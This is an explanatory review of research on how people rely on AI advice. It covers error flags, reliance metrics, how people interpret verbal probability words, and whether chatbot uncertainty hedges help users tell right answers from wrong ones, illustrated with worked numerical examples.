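When a system flags some answers, the lack of a flag on the others is also information. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls acting when an alarm sounds "compliance" and treating its silence as a sign of safety "reliance". "Reliance" already has a broader meaning here, so "responding to alarms" and "trusting silence" are clearer names.

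In the example, whether to check a flagged answer depends on the 29.6% of flagged answers that are wrong, and whether to accept an unflagged answer depends on the 1.2% of unflagged answers that are wrong. People can get one decision right and the other wrong. If each missed error wastes 20 minutes, a user who checks every answer is right to check the flagged ones, but the 865 checks of unflagged answers take more time than they save. If each missed error wastes 100 minutes, the mistake is to accept unflagged answers without checking. Checking only flagged answers would then take 1,135 minutes, including time lost to errors, compared with 1,000 for checking everything. A user who checked everything before the flag was introduced would lose time by relying on it. To detect either mistake, researchers have to record how often people check unflagged answers as well as flagged ones.

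*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, which was informative for some students and uninformative for others. Students partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display students were judging. A chatbot that writes its doubts into its answer may create the same difficulty, though a visual task alone can't establish this.

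False alarms can also weaken people's responses, an effect known as cry-wolf. Getty's group tested this in a laboratory by varying a warning's positive predictive value, the probability that it is true, and timing people's reactions. People reacted more slowly when this probability was lower. Slowing down is dangerous if the next alarm is real, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because an operator with other work may be right to finish a step before attending to an alarm that is usually false. The slowdown is an error only if it is greater than the consequences of delay and interruption justify, or if it persists after the alarm has improved.

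People may also respond to a fixed share of alarms, which the threshold rule does not predict. Under that rule, if all alarms look alike and carry the same stakes, a person should respond to all of them or to none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that only about 10% of participants did so. The other 90% responded about as often as they expected alarms to be true, which is called probability matching. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe it as an extreme form of people's general tendency to spread their choices even when doing so lowers their total reward.

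Matching can waste a lot of time. A user who applied it to the hypothetical flag would check about 40 of the 135 flagged answers and find about 12 errors. If each missed error takes up 20 minutes, matching would take about 803 minutes in total, compared with 335 for checking every flagged answer. If each takes up three minutes, matching would take only about four minutes more than checking nothing.

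Researchers can't tell from a response rate alone that someone is matching, though. A user who checks 30% of flagged answers may be choosing the 30% that look most suspicious, which could be an excellent strategy. Researchers can test this by seeing whether the checked answers were wrong more often than the flagged answers the user skipped.

### Scoring reliance on advice

In most experiments on AI advice, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer and then either keep their own or change it, without being able to check anything. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure. Researchers have developed several competing measures for it, and the same person can score well on one and badly on another.

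Suppose Nadia answers 100 true-or-false questions in this way. She gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right.

| Nadia's first answer | The AI's answer | Questions | What Nadia does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer every time |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps it 7 times, switches 3 times |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Keeps it 18 times, switches 12 times |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer every time |

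Nadia's agreement rate is 75%, because 75 of her final answers match the AI's. Her switching rate is 15%. For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI's figure. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. These measures show how much the AI influenced people, but not whether they were right to let it. Nadia's agreement and switching rates would have been the same if she had abandoned all ten of her right answers when the AI was wrong and accepted only five of its corrections.

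The traditional measures of over-reliance and under-reliance take into account whether the AI's answer is correct. Nadia's final answer matched the AI's on 13 of the 20 questions it got wrong, an over-reliance rate of 65%. She rejected 18 of its 80 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of 22.5%. On ten of those 13 questions, she had made the same mistake before she saw the AI's answer, so the over-reliance rate can make her seem more trusting than she is. She also finished with 69 correct answers, when accepting all of the AI's answers would have given her 80.

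*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) avoids counting such coincidences by leaving out every question on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. It calculates two scores from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong and gets correct advice switches to it. Nadia does so in 12 of 30 cases, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right and gets wrong advice keeps their own answer. Nadia does so in 7 of 10 cases, or 70%.

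Schemmer and colleagues used these scores to test whether explanations help people use advice. About 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them saw which words had influenced the AI. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result. Relative self-reliance barely changed, falling from 71.9% to 69.5%.

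Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. This suggests that they could hardly tell the two apart, and that they resisted wrong advice mostly because they resisted advice in general. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% rate of resisting wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. With explanations, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, which is some evidence, though not strong, that they could tell the two apart better.

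A change in only one of the two scores is just as easy to misread. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so people may just have become more willing to switch to the AI's answer. The two scores also exclude cases in which the AI confirms a person's mistake, and they count all errors as equally serious.

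They also score people by how the advice turned out, so following advice that was 90% likely to be right counts as a failure if the advice was wrong. Under the checking rule, by contrast, a user who checks 135 flagged answers and finds nothing wrong with 95 of them has made no mistakes.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, score a person's strategy instead of the outcome. They define reliance level as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. Nadia followed the AI in 15 of 40 disagreements, so her reliance level is 37.5%. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, and follows whichever has the better prospects.

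The comparison divides a person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

For simplicity, suppose an ideal decision-maker could always tell whether Nadia or the AI was right. They would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and get 90 answers right. Nadia switched to the AI's answer only 15 times, and the best possible score with 15 switches is 75. She scored 69, so she lost 15 points by following the AI too rarely and six by following it in the wrong cases. The traditional measure, an over-reliance rate of 65%, suggested instead that she followed the AI too often.

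Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with the AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their overall trust would not have helped much, but showing them where the AI tends to fail might have. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using their judgments, so no explanation could have made the team much better than the AI alone.

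The framework's main weakness is its ideal decision-maker. Researchers must estimate the best anyone could have done with the information on the screen. This is difficult when every case is a different text, because no case repeats often enough to show how likely each side was to be right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. Their method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not cover a person who compromises between two figures or thinks of a third answer.

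### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's makes an experiment less realistic, because most people who consult a chatbot have not written one down first. It can also make them reluctant to change that answer. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that doesn't require a first answer. It uses the AI's accuracy and how often people accept its answers, which together set the lowest and highest accuracy the final decisions can have. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its answers, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Their quality score, Q, is the person's position in that range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

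They illustrate its use with two imaginary types of explanation, both of which raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, acceptance falls from 50% to 30%, and people reject every wrong answer. With the second, acceptance rises to 90%, and the few answers people still reject are all correct. Q is 1 for the first type and 0 for the second, although the two would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

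Q is hard to compare between people who accept different amounts of advice. With the same AI, someone who accepts answers at random scores 0.5 on average if they accept half of them, but 0.3 if they accept 70%. Unless people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, Q also doesn't show whether the AI misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also uses signal detection theory. It counts a hit when people follow correct advice and a false alarm when they follow wrong advice, so a positive c here means reluctance to take advice. It covers ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when the AI was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages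 correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong reluctance to switch. People ended up right in roughly half of the disagreements, but would have been right in about 60% if they had always followed the AI.

Berger and colleagues also used d′ and c to predict whether people would do better with AI advice or when a person and the AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. The predictions were correct in 37 of 41 comparisons, so d′ and c seem to capture most of what matters about how people use advice in these tasks.

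A rise in a single score for "appropriate reliance" can still mislead, because accepting more advice, right or wrong, raises the score whenever most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But they increased people's acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, and people overrode wrong advice no more often than before.

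All these measures assume that a person can only accept or reject an answer, but a chatbot's user can often check it. Guo and colleagues' way of dividing losses can be extended to checking. Suppose that each error among the 1,000 answers wastes 20 minutes, and that a user checks 60 of the flagged answers and 100 of the unflagged ones, chosen at random. The total time lost is about 781 minutes, compared with 335 under the best policy. If the user had made the same 160 checks but started with all the flagged answers, the total would have been about 354. Checking too many answers therefore added only about 19 minutes, while checking the wrong ones added about 427. Urging this user to check more would do little good unless the extra checks went to flagged answers.

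## What probability do people infer from a model's words?

Users deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer need to know how likely it is to be wrong, but chatbots seldom give that as a number. They write that something is "likely" or "probably" true, or that they are "not sure", and users must infer a probability. Psychologists were studying how people infer probabilities from such words long before chatbots existed. Much of their evidence comes from intelligence analysis and climate science, where experts also have to tell others how sure they are.

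### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

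Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a false precision, and Kent stopped trying to get everyone to adopt them.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports Wark's survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who read analysts' reports. A phrase counted as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people gave it a probability within ten percentage points of the most common answer. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts within ten points of 70%. "Serious possibility" did not, with only 49% within ten points of 60%. Policy officers also tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did,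 so analysts were conveying less certainty than they intended.

People outside the intelligence agencies disagree even about "likely". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, the public's estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. This may be reasonable, since a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche is high for anyone about to ski down the slope.

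The avalanche example suggests that people interpret a word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on this effect. People infer a higher probability from the same word when the event is common than when it is rare. When two events are equally common, they infer a higher probability for the more serious one. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent. A plausible reason is that speakers soften bad news, and listeners correct for it.

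A father who reads that a dose is "possibly too high" may infer a higher probability than a tourist who reads that a museum is "possibly closed", even if the chatbot assigns both the same probability. A developer therefore can't test "possibly" on trivia questions and assume that people will interpret it the same way in medical advice.

### How researchers ask for a probability

The simplest method is to ask people for a single best estimate. These estimates are quick to collect and easy to average, but they can't distinguish someone who thinks "likely" means exactly 70% from someone who thinks it could mean anything from 50% to 90%. Asking for the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the word reveals this difference.

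A membership function gives more detail. The tester names a series of probabilities and asks how well the word describes each one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For "likely", someone might answer 0 at 40%, 0.5 at 60%, 1 at 75% and 0.6 at 95%, where they would rather say "almost certain". The curve shows where the word starts and stops being appropriate, but the tester needs many answers for each word.

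Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, used a less demanding method. They showed people answers containing expressions of confidence, asked for lower and upper limits on the probability each expression conveyed, and fitted a probability distribution to everyone's limits for each expression. For English expressions, the range averaged about 23 percentage points. The fitted distribution combines each person's vagueness with disagreement between people, so it differs from a membership function, though the two may look alike.

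Results also depend on which question people are asked. Terranova and colleagues asked what probability of being correct the AI seemed to assign to its answer, which tests comprehension. Other researchers ask how likely the answer is to be correct, and people's responses to that question also depend on how much they trust the AI.

### Testing an official vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a vocabulary like the one Kent wanted. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether people understood these words as the panel intended. In the study, 223 people at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the report, some slightly altered.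 For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the panel had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term. The table helped little, raising the share of participants' ranges that lay entirely within the official ones from 6% to 13.5% across the four main terms. Without printed numbers, a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

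Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%. For "very unlikely" it fell from 33% to 17%, still above the official limit of 10%.

The test itself may have caused some of these errors. The researchers rewrote several sentences to get enough negative terms, so participants had to judge statements such as it being "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A person could easily lose track of the double negative and give a high number. Estimates for extreme terms can also err further towards the middle of the scale than towards its end. But neither problem explains the low estimates for "very likely" in plain sentences.

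Budescu later led a much larger study of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where he worked, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. People interpreted the most extreme terms correctly twice as often when numbers were added.

Learning one official vocabulary doesn't necessarily help with another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. Chatbot users usually have no table defining these words. Even if a developer published one, the results with the IPCC's table suggest that few users would benefit unless the answer itself included the numbers.

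### Two scores for confidence

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence, as in the first group, from underconfidence, as in the second.

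Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, someone might give three correct answers ratings of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers ratings of 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher rating in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

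Confidence ratings can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The chatbot that labels every answer "ninety per cent sure", and is right that often, has an ECE of zero but an AUC of only 0.5 if ties count as half. If someone is consistently 20 points too confident, subtracting 20 points from every rating improves their ECE and leaves their AUC unchanged.

### What models know and what people think they know

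*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in January 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a model's confidence with people's confidence in it, measuring both for the same answers.

The researchers took the model's confidence from its internal calculations, which users don't see. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability of the letter the model chose, relative to the other three. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

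To measure human confidence, the researchers showed people each question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Each participant rated 40 answers. The researchers used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 others saw explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write with low, medium or high confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The table shows the results, including those for wording that matched the models' internal confidence.

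| Model | Whose confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
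| | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model's and people's calibration the calibration gap. With ordinary explanations, it was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because people were overconfident, but small for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap, which is the same difference in AUC, was large for all three. Given one correct and one wrong answer, people rated the correct one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one roughly 75% to 78% of the time.

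The discrimination gap is the stronger finding. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the resulting set was unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered only 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they came from. Someone with a realistic impression of the model's usual accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident in its answers. That effect can't explain the low AUC, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change their order.

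In the second experiment, people's ratings rose with the confidence expressed, from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", for all three models. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but without improving their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. The long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers varied the expressed confidence regardless of the model's actual confidence.

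The low-confidence explanations differed in content as well as tone. The models had to explain why they were unsure, and they often gave reasons to doubt the answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 said it was not sure about a correct answer and then named a different one. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the stated confidence and the rest of the explanation, except in the shortest version, where only the statement of confidence varied.

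To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment, keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" ratings if the model's confidence was at most 65%, and "sure" ratings if it was above 75%. Matched wording improved both scores for all three models, though people's discrimination was still worse than the models'.

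The researchers chose these thresholds to get the best scores from the same data, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new participants. But the average over all the thresholds they tried with GPT-3.5 (ECE 0.203, AUC 0.649) was still better than the result for ordinary explanations. A third experiment, in which 81 people saw explanations rewritten with different levels of confidence, gave similar results. These experiments don't show how people would respond to a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People might learn to pay more attention to the wording because it would be more informative.

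Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most people lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them. This result does not establish whether hedges improve decisions when people have other options.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's wording might not reflect its internal confidence. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people may prefer long, assured explanations. Or a model that has committed to an answer may generate text that supports it. The experiments did not test either possibility.

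The three models date from 2022 to 2024 and are several generations old, so these scores are not estimates for the chatbots people use in late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and express doubt differently. People's tendency to trust longer explanations may have changed less, because it concerns people rather than models, though users now have more experience with chatbots.

### The same hedge in other languages

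All participants in those experiments were native English speakers in the United States. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models express confidence in five languages and how people respond in four of them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and prompted the models to express certainty or uncertainty in their answers. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

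GPT-4o's wording also reflected some of the habits of each language. In Japanese, where speakers often soften what they say, 59% of its expressions were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong.

The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Testing the same people in both languages matters because otherwise a difference between Japanese and English could just mean that Japanese participants trusted AI more.

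People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they took the hedges as politeness rather than doubt. Making a chatbot hedge more in Japanese might therefore reduce reliance less than developers expect.

Rathi and colleagues calculated "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, it was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are estimates, not observed rates of reliance on wrong answers. The calculation combines errors on one set of questions with reliance on another, and it assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave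 less often in Japanese.

Terranova and colleagues directly asked speakers of seven languages what probabilities they inferred from 80 answers per language, which GPT-5 mini had written with varying levels of confidence. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the least confident expressions than speakers of the other languages did. Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most confident ones, although Japanese speakers in Rathi's experiment relied more on the AI. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because people can judge that an AI sounds less sure and still rely on it. The expressions also differed between languages, so the results may partly reflect differences in GPT-5 mini's writing.

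The sample was small, with seven to ten people per language. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave clearly high values to low-certainty expressions or low values to high-certainty ones, which removed three of the ten Hindi speakers. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless participants, but it may also exclude the people a comprehension test needs to find, those who sincerely misunderstood the expressions.

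### Do models attach the same numbers to words?

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign each of 11 probability expressions a number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

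The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked the model in a separate conversation what number the word meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. A model can therefore give sensible definitions without choosing its words consistently.

Even if a model uses words consistently, it may not use "likely" for answers that are likely to be right. To test this, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier studies to compile the average probability people assign to each of 115 expressions. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions in their answers, then converted the expressions into these probabilities. The probabilities predicted which answers were correct better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question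 set. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than its correct ones.

Duan and colleagues then used each model's record of right and wrong answers to calculate what probability each of its uncertainty words should stand for. Software can apply these probabilities automatically, but a person can hardly memorise a different meaning of "likely" for every chatbot. It would be more practical for developers to make models use these words in their ordinary sense.

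### When calibration and comprehension come apart

A user's estimate can go wrong because the model's confidence is wrong, because its words do not reflect that confidence, or because the user misunderstands the words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa. A developer who reports good calibration may therefore be describing internal probabilities that users never see.

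Even well-calibrated words can mislead. Suppose a chatbot uses "likely" for answers that are right 75% of the time, checking an answer takes one minute, and an uncaught error wastes five. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 20%, so these answers are worth checking. But a user who takes "likely" to mean 90% will think the chance of an error is 10% and skip the check. Over 100 such answers, this user loses 125 minutes to errors, when checking every answer would have taken 100.

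A user who understands "likely" correctly can still be misled if the accuracy of the chatbot's "likely" answers varies by subject. Those answers might be right 95% of the time in geography and 55% in medicine. With equal numbers of each, they would be right 75% of the time overall, which matches the meaning of "likely", but the father asking about a painkiller needs the figure for medicine.

Understanding a model's words correctly doesn't help if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose the developer intends "very likely" to mean 90% and the user understands this, but the answers are right only 60% of the time. With the same time per check and per error as before, the user will skip every check and lose 200 minutes per 100 answers instead of 100 minutes. A user who thinks "very likely" means 60% would fail a comprehension test but make the right decision. A tester therefore has to compare the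 user's interpretation with the intended meaning, and the intended meaning with the model's accuracy.

Replacing words with percentages addresses only the first comparison. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by late-2026 standards. Internal probabilities were best calibrated, followed by how often a model repeated its answer when asked again, then its verbal hedges. The percentages that models stated were the worst calibrated, although they are the easiest for users to understand.

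## Do statements of uncertainty make people rely on the right answers?

A user can interpret a hedge correctly and still respond to it badly, for example by rejecting a correct answer. To find out whether hedges help, researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately. A hedge is useful only if it lowers reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones.

Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and adding "I'm not sure" to all of them makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept each one. People would then reject nine more right answers and one more wrong one. The hedge is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An experimenter who tested only wrong answers would see reliance on errors fall by 10 points and might conclude that the hedge worked.

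People lose fewer right answers for each wrong one they avoid if the chatbot hedges a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose it hedged eight of ten wrong answers and nine of 90 right ones, and each hedge made people 10 percentage points less likely to rely on the answer. On average, people would avoid 0.8 wrong answers and reject 0.9 right ones. Even badly placed hedges can help if they make people check answers more closely, since people may then find the errors themselves. Several experiments test only whether hedges help in this way, because the researchers add them without regard to whether the answer is right.

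### Hedges in a medical search engine

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

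One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Everyone could use other sources.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
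| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI (agreement by coincidence) | 58.4% | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced people's overall agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. They also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, none statistically significant, possibly because people more often took "I'm not sure" to mean that the system had a limitation, while an impersonal hedge could just mean that the medical evidence was unclear.

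First-person hedges pass this test, since agreement with wrong answers fell by about 15 points and agreement with right ones did not fall. But people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People without AI gave the same wrong answers only 35% of the time and had the highest overall accuracy, though the AI search engine was wrong half the time, so few people would have benefited from using it.

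The result is less favourable when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within the same group. First-person hedges lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 points and with right answers by 3 or 4. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by about 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones. If 90 of 100 answers were right and all 100 were hedged, effects of this size would lead people to reject three or four right answers for each wrong one they avoided with first-person hedges, and about seven with impersonal hedges.

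The two comparisons differ partly because people in the first-person group also accepted wrong answers without hedges less often (56%, compared with 67% in the group that saw no hedges). Seeing some hedges may have made them warier of the whole system, or the groups may have differed by chance. Kim and colleagues describe their analysis of right and wrong answers as exploratory, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

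The experiment also shows why researchers should directly record whether people check sources. People reported basing their answer on the linked sources 64% to 72% of the time, but they clicked on a link only 31% to 35% of the time. Some had apparently read only the titles of the links. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

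A hedge at the start of an answer does not show the user which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more precise signals work better. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions from the collection Kim and colleagues used. They saw answers written by GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or use a search panel, and the researchers logged both.

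Four groups of 48 people saw different versions of the answers. The first saw plain answers. The second saw a bar showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw "relation-level" uncertainty, a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. The fourth saw "token-level" uncertainty, in which individual words were shaded red, with darker shading where the model had given the word a lower probability.

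| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram with scores for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, although a warning is supposed to lower it. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. In a second set of estimates in the same paper, it rose by 6 points for right answers and 11 for wrong ones. People did not seem to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones in either set. The score for the whole answer seemed to move both agreement rates in the wrong direction, but its effect on overall agreement was not statistically significant.

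Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shaded words provide "local reassurance". If only a few words are red, users may take the lack of shading elsewhere to mean that the rest of the answer is safe. This would often be wrong because the shading reflects how uncertain the model was about which word to use. A model can assign similar probabilities to "usually" and "typically", a choice that makes no difference to the user, and then assign a high probability to the name of the wrong drug.

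If the AI were right nine times in ten, shading could still raise accuracy without helping people find errors. For every 100 answers, the same 6-point increases would lead people to accept about five more right answers and fewer than one more wrong answer.

### When a signal replaces a check

The diagram left agreement almost unchanged, but people checked less, even though they were less confident in their own final answers. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for plain answers, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

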